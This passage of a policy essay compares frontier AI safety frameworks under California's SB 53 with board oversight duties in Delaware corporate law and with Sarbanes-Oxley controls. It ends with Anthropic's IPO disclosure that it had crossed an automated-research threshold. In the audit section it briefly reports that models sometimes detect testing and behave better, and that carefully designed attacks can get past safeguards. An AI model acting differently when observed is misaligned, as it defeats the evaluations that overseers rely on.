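Policy analyst Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescribed content arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary of his case, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* makes a similar argument for minimum standards that can evolve.

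The history of one threshold supports Ball. Under its 2025 framework, Anthropic would take a further precaution if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Version 3.0 changed the threshold to whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers found that ambiguous, so version 3.1 clarified that "progress" meant progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers.

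By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had two alternative tests. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly results from automation. A legislature that had copied the 2025 wording into a statute would now be enforcing a test that Anthropic has dropped.

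Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she doesn't think the regulated companies should write them either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit body sets the rules and a federal agency oversees it. Frontier AI has no equivalent body, and one would have a harder job because methods for measuring catastrophic risk are much less developed than methods for measuring profit.

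Ball's argument is also stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. A test for biological weapons skills may be out of date within a year. A rule about who can block a release, or how often outsiders must check the company's work, would last much longer. SaferAI's results fit this distinction, since companies already have good examples to copy in governance but not in risk analysis. A law could therefore prescribe governance rules and leave the tests unspecified.

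### Does liability make companies promise less?

If exact promises are a legal risk under SB 53, we should expect some companies to lower theirs to the legal minimum.

Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a yearly review. The change is small, but it is unusually direct evidence that regulation influenced a company's framework, because Microsoft gave regulation as the reason.

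xAI's revision is more ambiguous. The company had promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. That was a very lenient limit, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) objected that xAI did not specify how crossing its thresholds would lead to safeguards. But anyone with the test results could tell whether a model had passed. In June 2026, xAI replaced the number with general criteria for accepting "systemic risk", the term used in EU law. It published no account of the change, so it is unclear whether legal caution, European drafting conventions or a wish to release less honest models lay behind it.

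Meta's 2026 revision of its framework added 57 commitments but loosened its response to high-risk models, changing the label from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta now allows release if safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level and there is strong evidence that they can withstand attack. Google DeepMind's first revision of 2026, version 3.1, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

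Zhu's study covers twelve revisions by seven developers, in which 306 existing commitments changed materially. About 75% of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share was 78% in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% in later ones. If liability were the main reason for weaker promises, the share should have risen after the law took effect.

This is a crude test, because there are few revisions in each period and some of the later ones concern voluntary policies that carry no liability. The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If those are included, just under half of all the changes weakened commitments. AI models did much of the coding, and although Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, no second person checked the coding independently.

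The timing of individual changes also suggests that liability is not the main cause, and competition explains them better than fear of a $1 million fine. Before SB 53 became law, OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" in April 2025, and Google DeepMind deleted the figure from a threshold that had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)". Google DeepMind described the definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement. Anthropic retreated from pausing after the law took effect, but did so in its voluntary policy.

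Liability probably affects where companies put their promises more than how many they make. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy and use more cautious wording in the document that California can enforce. The public may then see as many promises as before, though the state can enforce only some of them. Measuring this effect properly would require comparing every commitment in each company's two documents, and ideally also examining companies that use a single framework for both purposes.

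Companies can also still weaken their promises without drawing much attention. The justification SB 53 requires need not list every change. In the eight revisions that companies explained at all, Zhu found that the explanations omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they identified the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

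Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, which largely solves this problem. It did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision of all. In its long explanation of that version, Anthropic openly defended ending the pause commitment but left out 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might require stronger safeguards.

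## The board's duty to oversee

Corporate law requires a developer's board of directors to oversee the company's legal compliance, although SB 53 gives the board no specific role. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to learn whether their company is breaking the law and must not ignore what they learn. Shareholders can sue directors who fail in this duty, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case.

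### From Caremark to Stone v. Ritter

For decades, Delaware directors could trust their employees until something made them suspicious. Chancellor William Allen asked for more in 1996, when he reviewed the settlement of a lawsuit against the directors of Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Allen wrote that a board has to assure itself that the company's reporting systems will give it timely and accurate information about legal compliance. According to *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2020), his opinion reflected the growing importance of compliance programs in prosecution and sentencing.

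In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to breach the duty. Directors can completely fail to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a clear warning, or "red flag". Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

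The court treated such a breach as disloyalty, so Delaware companies cannot excuse their directors in advance from paying damages for it, though they can for carelessness.

The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in fines because employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. Its directors still won because they had put considerable resources into a compliance program, and the program's failure did not prove they had acted in bad faith.

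### What the Blue Bell board never heard

A company can have plenty of safety paperwork while its directors know almost nothing about safety. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder obtained the board's records and sued.

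Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for complaints, an outside laboratory and an outside auditor. Government inspectors visited regularly. These checks found the problem. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, and managers received the results.

According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report on it. The minutes for 2014 mention an audit that "went well" but none of the positive listeria tests. The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials notified the company of listeria in its samples, and did not discuss the finding. The company issued its first recall four days later.

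A lower court dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder was really complaining about how well they worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that following food regulations "in a nominal way" did not mean that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. It was also not enough that managers regularly told directors about operations in general, since that happens at almost every company's board meetings. The court had to read the complaint in the shareholder's favour, and it decided only that the case could go on, not that the directors were liable.

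An AI developer could easily repeat Blue Bell's mistake. Its testers might follow the safety framework and report that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, while the board hears only that the launch is on schedule. Under *Marchand*, directors who never tried to receive such reports cannot defend themselves by saying that nobody told them, which makes Laufer's "winking" riskier for them.

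### Why most claims fail

The claim against the directors belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to bring it must usually show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. One way is to show that at least half of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholder has to support this with specific facts before getting access to internal emails or questioning witnesses.

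Shareholders usually lose these claims because the company had some system for informing the board. Strine's examples are a relevant committee, a regular procedure for reporting to the board, and the use of outside auditors or consultants. General Motors' directors defeated such a claim, even though customers had been injured and killed, because the company had a system for reporting risks to them and the shareholders could argue only that it should have been better.

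This is close to the test that worried Krawiec, who counted directors' liability among the areas of law where courts rely on compliance structures. A committee is easy to create but hard for outsiders to evaluate. But if courts instead held directors liable whenever a system failed, they would be judging difficult decisions in hindsight, and capable people might refuse to serve on the boards of dangerous companies.

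Two rulings about McDonald's show how much depends on the response to a warning. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed that the company's head of human resources had ignored sexual harassment. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2023) extended the duty to oversee to officers, the senior managers who run a company from day to day. The court said the officer "could not consciously ignore red flags", as quoted by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). He also had to try to get the information he needed to do his job and to report to the chief executive and the board.

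Five weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against the directors, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2023). The directors had also received warnings, but they had acted on them.

### Minutes as evidence and performance

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records before they sue. Ryan Philp, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Legal Dive that vigorous use of this right had helped a handful of oversight claims survive since 2019, after almost none had before. In *Marchand*, the shareholder could point to meeting after meeting where the minutes did not mention listeria.

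Companies also have reasons to hand over records. Hamermesh and Wachter (2021) explain that Delaware judges consider an unusual amount of factual material when deciding whether to dismiss a shareholder suit, which encourages defendants to supply it. A company with good minutes may be able to end the case early.

After a 2021 ruling against Boeing, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) stressed that boards should document their safety oversight in a form that the company can give to shareholders. *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*, a commentary by another firm, Cooley, notes that strong records can help a company even before a suit begins.

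This advice is sensible, but it gives directors a reason to write minutes for a future judge. A board that sits through a five-minute presentation and files sixty slides may look more diligent than one that argues about a safety problem for two hours and records one sentence. Delaware strengthened this incentive in March 2025 by limiting most shareholder inspections to formal records such as minutes and board presentations, which makes it harder for shareholders to get emails that might contradict those records.

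### Boeing before and after its safety committee

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety and that the directors had ignored the first crash as a warning. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed in September 2021. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, more than 200 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The directors' insurers, rather than the directors themselves, paid the money to Boeing.

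Boeing also agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee, put more safety experts on the board and greatly increase reporting to directors. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They kept no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Regulators later alleged 97 rule violations at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems.

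Shareholders sued again, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn dismissed the case, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026 (Zurn, 2026). The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from board reports. Zurn found that many of these warnings concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, or had no clear connection to the missing bolts. The directors knew that the aviation regulator had sent Boeing formal notices, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about.

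Some of the reports were fairly specific. Directors learned that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, that the rate of these errors had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023, and that attempts to fix this had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because managers were still working on the problem.

Zurn worried that the shareholders' theory would make thorough reports evidence of disloyalty. She is right that directors would then have a reason to ask for fewer reports. But her approach lets directors rely on a report that pairs each danger with a plan to reduce it, even if the plan has not worked for two years. An AI developer's board could likewise rely on quarterly reports that attackers keep breaking a model's safeguards and that staff are working on improvements.

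The door plug incident caused only minor injuries, and Boeing might have had worse accidents without its new committee. One company's history is not enough to establish whether such committees help, but it does show that a board can receive a lot of safety information without learning what is happening on the factory floor.

### Have boards changed?

The early success of oversight claims after *Marchand* did not last. The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted 21 trial court rulings after that decision on whether to dismiss such claims. Four of the first nine claims survived (44%), but only one of the next twelve did (8%). With so few cases, the drop could be chance. If the odds of survival had not changed, a drop at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. Shareholders may also have brought weaker cases after seeing the early successes.

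Scholars disagree about how much the law has changed. *Max Oversight Duties* (Shapira, 2022) treats the first Boeing ruling as part of a new era of heightened duties. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025), a study of every Delaware Caremark case, concludes that boards have changed their practices in response to a threat that courts rarely carry out. Both could be partly right, because directors may act out of fear of a lawsuit they would probably win. But the changes in practice could mean that directors ask better questions or only that they keep longer minutes.

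The best figures on board structure come from Armour and colleagues, who found that fewer than 5% of US public companies had a separate compliance committee. A company can assign compliance to its audit committee instead, but compliance committees have written mandates for much more focused oversight. The study was circulating as a draft when the court decided *Marchand*, so it doesn't cover what boards did afterwards.

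Companies that had been prosecuted were much more likely to have such a committee, though prosecutors demanded one in only five of 374 settlements and plea deals. Being in a heavily regulated industry made little difference. These findings suggest that boards take compliance more seriously after the company gets caught. Companies were also more likely to have a committee if one of their directors had served on another company's board that had one.

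Armour and colleagues say their data do not permit any causal interpretation. They suggest that a company may avoid creating a committee because investors could take it as a sign of trouble. If so, a law requiring every frontier developer to have a safety committee would remove that stigma.

There is some evidence that boards can affect conduct. Nguyen, Hagendorff and Eshraghi, in *Can Bank Boards Prevent Misconduct?*, examined regulators' enforcement actions against US banks and concluded that boards' monitoring and advice were effective in preventing misconduct. This is more encouraging than a count of committees because it concerns what companies did. But unlike AI developers, banks have government examiners who regularly look for violations.

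None of these studies shows that the Caremark duty has made any company safer. Researchers could compare accidents or violations at Delaware companies with those at similar companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after *Marchand*. That comparison might miss an effect, because boards in other states often follow Delaware practice.

### What a framework would prove against an AI developer's board

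Boards of AI developers oversee safety in different ways. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can halt a model's release. At Anthropic, the full board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary, so the duty to oversee under Delaware law falls on Alphabet's board.

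Delaware law does not govern every developer. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, a Texas company.

The duty is probably strongest at companies that do little besides develop AI. Model safety is almost as central to Anthropic as ice cream safety was to Blue Bell. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising and many other businesses, so they could more plausibly explain why they spent less time on AI safety.

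In a lawsuit, directors could use a published framework as evidence that they had a system. The framework would help them most if it required staff to send test results to the board and the minutes showed that the directors received and discussed them. A framework that leaves everything to managers would be much closer to Blue Bell's sanitation manual. SaferAI's low scores for governance suggest that many frameworks would be weak evidence.

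Shareholders could use the same document against the directors. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold until a specific safeguard is ready. The board sees slides showing that a model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguard is unfinished, but approves the release anyway. Because of SB 53, the directors could not defend this as a business decision. They would be knowingly letting the company break the law, which Delaware directors have no discretion to do.

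SB 53 could therefore influence companies more through directors' fear of personal liability than through its fines, but only if the framework is specific. If the framework only tells staff to weigh all the evidence, the same board slides describe a risk that managers are handling. The threat of a shareholder suit thus gives companies another reason to keep their legal promises vague and put the specific ones in a separate voluntary policy.

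### Harm to people outside the company

The Caremark duty protects the company and its shareholders. The $237.5 million Boeing settlement went to the company, not to the families of people killed in the crashes. Shareholders have little to sue over when a serious breach has not yet cost the company anything.

The interests of shareholders and the public can also conflict before anything goes wrong. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $2 billion from releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage to other people. Shareholders can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks worthwhile to them, even though the expected damage to others is $5 billion. If the release is lawful, directors could discuss these figures, record the discussion and approve the release without breaching the duty.

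The duty protects outsiders mainly where another law already protects them. Mine safety laws forbade what the coal company Massey Energy was doing, so in a 2011 case its shareholders could accuse the leadership of disloyalty for putting miners at risk. For AI, much of the relevant law is what the developer wrote in its own framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This allows directors to turn down the profitable release in the example. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not people a model might harm, and at an unlisted company the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares.

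OpenAI accepted a stricter condition when it restructured in October 2025. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general negotiated that condition, so enforcing it does not depend on investors who might profit from a risky release.

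## Signed certifications and audited controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

Boards depend on managers for most of what they know about a company, and outside investors know even less. In 2001 and 2002, the energy trader Enron and the phone company WorldCom collapsed after publishing false accounts that their auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Its section on ethics codes led to a lot of copied text, but its much stricter sections on accounts require named executives to sign the company's statements about itself and other people to check them.

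### Four checks on a company's accounts

Much of the Act concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and misconduct. For example, a company may require staff to check every supplier's invoice before paying it, but an outsider can't tell from reading the rule whether they follow it.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement or omission, that they have evaluated the controls meant to bring them important information, and that they have told the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses. An executive who signs while knowing that staff skip the invoice checks has personally made a false statement. Signing also makes "winking" riskier, because the executive has vouched for the system that should have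 revealed the problem. Under a separate section, willfully certifying a false financial report carries up to 20 years in prison.

Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. They might pull a few dozen invoices and look for evidence that someone checked them. If they find a material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts, they must disclose it.

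Section 404(b) adds attestation, an outside auditor's signed opinion on whether the company's statement about its controls is correct. The auditor chooses and tests its own sample of invoices. It has less reason than the managers to overlook a problem, although the company pays its fee.

Finally, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. Before the Act, auditors largely policed themselves. Now an inspector can ask why an auditor tested so few invoices. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes the board as a private nonprofit with public powers. The SEC appoints its five directors, only two of whom are auditors. Fees on listed companies and audit firms pay for the board, which by 2014 had more than 600 staff and a budget of $180 million a year.

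SB 53 has few of these checks:

| Check | Accounts of a large listed company | Safety framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Named executives sign | Every quarter | Not required |
| Managers test the controls and publish a verdict | Every year | Yearly review of the framework, but no published verdict on whether the controls worked |
| An outsider attests | Every year | Not required in California; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
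| A public body inspects the outsider | Yes | No |

The two laws do share a basic design. With Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress relied on investors to punish companies with weak controls instead of ordering companies to improve them. A 1977 law already required controls that give "reasonable assurances" of accurate accounts. A company may keep a system that its auditor considers weak if it discloses the weakness.

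### Do companies disclose their weaknesses?

Investors react when companies disclose a material weakness. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study in which share prices fell by an average of 0.95% on disclosure. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $9.5 million, or more than nine times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Another study found that the yearly return investors demanded rose by 0.93 percentage points after a first disclosure and fell by 1.51 points once the company fixed the problem.

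Most companies fix the material weaknesses they disclose, but many take years. Of 733 companies that disclosed one in the three years to the end of 2006, 59% had fixed it within a year. After three years, 30% were still disclosing the same weakness.

A bigger problem is that many companies don't disclose their weaknesses at all. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later made a material restatement, a correction to accounts they had already published. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness beforehand. Some of the others may have had sound controls and made an honest mistake, and a weakness is easier to see once the error is known. But these explanations are unlikely to account for all of the remaining two-thirds.

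Companies may also have good reason to stay silent. In a later study with Biyu Wu, Rice and Weber compared companies that had reported a weakness in time with those that hadn't, among companies that later restated their accounts. Those that hadn't were less likely to face class actions or SEC sanctions, and less likely to lose their managers and auditors. The researchers think this is because managers who never reported a weakness can plausibly say they didn't know about it. But the companies that did report may have had worse problems to begin with. If the researchers are right, companies can face worse consequences under section 404 for reporting a weakness than for staying silent, and SB 53 may create the same problem for developers with detailed test records.

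Restatements reveal only the errors that somebody found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how much fraud stays hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which brought its former clients under unusually close scrutiny. For example, if that scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of them while normal checks exposed it at 1% of other companies, and both groups committed fraud equally often, normal checks would be finding at most a third of it. The share would be lower if the extra scrutiny also missed some.

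Dyck and his colleagues found that roughly a third of frauds are normally detected. They estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, the normal detection rate is higher than they estimate. The test also relies mostly on frauds that began before Sarbanes-Oxley, so it is better evidence of the problem Congress faced than of how well the Act works.

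### What happened to the accounts themselves

To measure the effect of section 404, researchers need similar companies that did not have to comply. Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) used a size cutoff to find them. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay complying, so those just below the line can be compared with those just above it. The companies that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, which suggests that they became slower to count doubtful income. But they also faced real costs, and overall the law reduced the market value of small companies. Coates and Srinivasan cite evidence that some companies deliberately stayed below the line, so comparisons at the cutoff have to account for this.

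Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) examined auditor attestation alone by studying small companies that had to assess their own controls but did not need an auditor's opinion on them. Between 2007 and 2014, the exemption saved these companies an estimated $388 million in audit fees. But some failed to report weaknesses and so did not fix them, which reduced their later earnings by an estimated $719 million. Investors also overvalued those companies by a total of $935 million until the problems came out. The two losses overlap because lower earnings can lower share prices, and both figures depend on estimating which companies had hidden weaknesses.

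These results look less favourable to the exemption than Iliev's, but they cover a later period. Iliev studied the first years of section 404, when compliance was most expensive. In 2007, the oversight board relaxed its auditing standard, letting auditors concentrate on the main risks and rely more on other people's work. Most companies in an SEC survey said the changes had cut their costs by at least a quarter.

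After the Act, some companies seem to have switched to kinds of manipulation that auditors couldn't object to. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) distinguished two ways of inflating profits. A company can change its accounting, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or change its business, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring next quarter's sales forward. Accounting manipulation had been increasing before the Act and fell after it, while manipulation through business decisions had been declining and then rose. Such business decisions are usually legal, but they can do the company more lasting harm than an optimistic estimate.

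The comparison was between periods before and after the Act, so the scandals themselves could have caused some of the shift. But a similar shift could easily happen in AI if auditors checked only whether a developer ran the tests in its framework, because the developer could promise fewer or easier tests.

Coates and Srinivasan conclude that financial reporting seems to have improved after the Act, though there is only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. In a 2005 survey of finance chiefs at large companies, 83% agreed that the Act had increased investors' confidence, but only 33% agreed that it had reduced fraud. The finance chiefs could be wrong about fraud, which they have an interest in playing down. If they are right, investors' confidence rose more than the accounts justified.

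### The dispute over costs

In the SEC's survey of 2,901 companies, 19% saw a net benefit from section 404 for the years completed after the 2007 reforms, rising to 26% for the year then in progress. For the completed years, 20% thought the costs and benefits were equal. Most companies therefore still thought section 404 wasn't worth the cost to them, though they had little reason to count benefits to anyone else. Company directors in another study worried that compliance was drawing attention away from managing actual risks.

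Critics also blamed the Act for driving companies off the stock market. From 2002 to 2004, 370 companies withdrew their shares from SEC registration while continuing to operate, more than four times as many per year as from 1998 to 2001, when 114 did so. But the companies that withdrew tended to be small and struggling, with poor accounting, so investors as a group may not have lost much.

The claim that the Act discouraged companies from going public has less support. The number of small companies going public fell in 2001, before the Act passed, and did not recover after Congress exempted them from much of it. Economists disagree about whether section 404 discouraged investment. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018) points to an opposite effect, since more transparent companies may be able to raise money more cheaply.

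The cost argument was strongest for small companies, and Congress largely accepted it, permanently exempting companies worth less than $75 million from attestation in 2010. The argument is much weaker for frontier AI. A $5 million safety audit would take up 1% of annual revenue at a developer just above SB 53's threshold, but less than 0.01% at one earning $17 billion a quarter. For the larger company, the main expense would be any delay to a release during the audit.

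According to Coates and Srinivasan, opponents of the Act could campaign on figures that supporters could not match, because its direct costs were easy to measure and its benefits were at least ten times harder to estimate. Supporters of AI safety audits would have an even harder time, because the audits' main benefit would be catastrophes that did not happen.

### Why accounts are easier to check than AI safety

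Accountants have detailed written standards. If a customer pays $3 million in advance for three years of software, the company normally counts $1 million as revenue each year, and two competent accountants will usually agree on this. No comparable rule determines when a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a biological weapon. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, covers how a company organises its work but does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

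Developers also keep changing their own standards. Anthropic put four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. An auditor could check the company against whichever version applied, but would find it difficult to compare results from one year to the next.

Accounting also involves judgement. A bank has to estimate how many borrowers will default, and its auditor has to decide whether the estimate is reasonable. But the auditor can compare the estimate with thousands of past defaults, while a developer predicting that its safeguards will prevent a catastrophe has no such record.

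Accounting errors also tend to surface. If a company invents a sale, the customer never pays, and eventually somebody notices that the cash is missing. The company then has to restate its accounts, so researchers like Rice and Weber can see which earlier reports were wrong. Some AI safety errors surface too, for example when an outsider breaks a safeguard that the developer called robust. But a developer could wrongly conclude that a model is safe and never find out, because nobody with the necessary skill and motive tried to misuse it.

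An auditor can learn a lot about accounts from a small sample. If 5% of a company's invoices are wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen invoices are all correct is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty correct invoices are therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Another auditor can check the same invoices a year later.

The same method would work for some parts of a safety framework. OpenAI's legal framework requires several people to approve access to model weights, so an auditor could sample 60 occasions when someone had access and look for the approvals. The auditor could also check whether staff ran each test on time and whether the results reached the board. If the developer keeps the model and the test logs, another team can repeat the tests.

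Sampling is much less useful for judging whether the safeguards work. A model might refuse 10,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and still comply with one that an attacker has carefully designed. An error rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for invoices, but one successful request for help with a biological weapon could cause a disaster. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result.

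A Sarbanes-Oxley for AI could therefore give outsiders decent evidence that a developer followed its framework. It would give much weaker evidence about whether following the framework made a catastrophe less likely. Even the evidence of compliance might be less reliable than it seems, since most companies with faulty accounts had not reported a weakness in their controls, even though accounting had decades of standards and well-funded inspectors.

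### Anthropic's safety threshold in its share prospectus

Anthropic became subject to securities law on a large scale in autumn 2026. On 26 October it filed to sell shares to the public, and in November it listed on Nasdaq, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A company that sells shares must tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk factors total about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

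A long list of warnings is weak evidence of candour, because warnings also protect a company against later lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. The State of AI, a news site, argues that a company in this position is exposed whatever it writes, because a frank description gives lawyers a written admission that the product may be catastrophically dangerous, and the company's own staff may contradict a mild one.

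The filing's most informative passage about safety concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automated research, which a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the passage:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
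- On 2 November, it added that it had already failed to identify such an acceleration in time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes another addition, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It removed the sentence about current models.

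Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public seems to have learned from a document written for investors that the company had met one of its main safety thresholds. The filing did not identify the future models or give the expected size and date of the acceleration, so readers could not judge the forecast.

Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic put the estimate just below two in a private version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated that one set of its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could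 not tell that the estimate was within 2% of the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models at that time were low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

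### Did securities law make Anthropic more candid?

Anthropic changed the wording quickly while it was preparing to sell shares, but this does not prove that securities law was the reason. METR published its review between the second and third versions, and Anthropic may have had new evidence of its own.

The law did give the company a strong reason to be careful. People who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses caused by a material misstatement in the prospectus without proving that the company intended to mislead them. If a misstatement about safety had later reduced the value of the $81.3 billion in shares by 1%, the loss would have been $813 million, far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

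Investors have a harder case when the statement is an opinion, as many judgements about safety thresholds are. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a misstatement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. So a company that tells investors it is below a threshold has good reason to say so if it is only just below.

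The SEC also keeps every securities filing online, which let Zinner compare the three versions. Anthropic withdrew the early versions of its California compliance framework from its website, so readers can't compare them.

But investors need to know about a danger only if it could affect them financially. The State of AI points out that disclosure rules assume the worst outcome is a loss of money. This leaves a gap, especially at large companies with many products. A safety failure that would matter greatly to Anthropic's shareholders might be too small to matter to Alphabet's, even if it put the public in equal danger.

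Anthropic's shareholders also have limited power to act on what they learn. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders can sell or sue but can't outvote the founders on those matters.

### Which safety statements the Act covers

Anthropic's executives must now certify its quarterly and annual reports under section 302. New public companies get extra time before section 404 applies, and smaller ones can put off the auditor's attestation for up to five years. Anthropic is too large for the longer delay, so it will probably publish its first control assessment and auditor's opinion in early 2028.

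That opinion will cover only controls over financial reporting. The auditor would have to report a material weakness if Anthropic's staff regularly counted the same revenue twice, but not if they regularly skipped a test of a model's biological weapons skills. The exception would be if skipping the test affected the accounts, for instance by creating a legal liability that the company failed to record. Anthropic could therefore receive a clean opinion on its financial controls while breaking its safety framework.

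Section 302 reaches further, because executives certify the whole report, including anything it contains about AI safety. The controls they evaluate must also bring them everything the company has to disclose, financial or not. If investors need to know that Anthropic has crossed a safety threshold, its chief executive needs a reliable way to find out. But no outside auditor has to attest to these broader controls, so the executives' signatures are the only one of the four checks that applies to safety information.

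## Auditors, inspectors and monitors from outside

An outside auditor can read a developer's test logs and find out whether staff followed the framework. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who have a reason not to look too closely if they want to keep the client. Four economists measured this problem at factories in India and found a way to reduce it.

### How Gujarat's auditors became more honest

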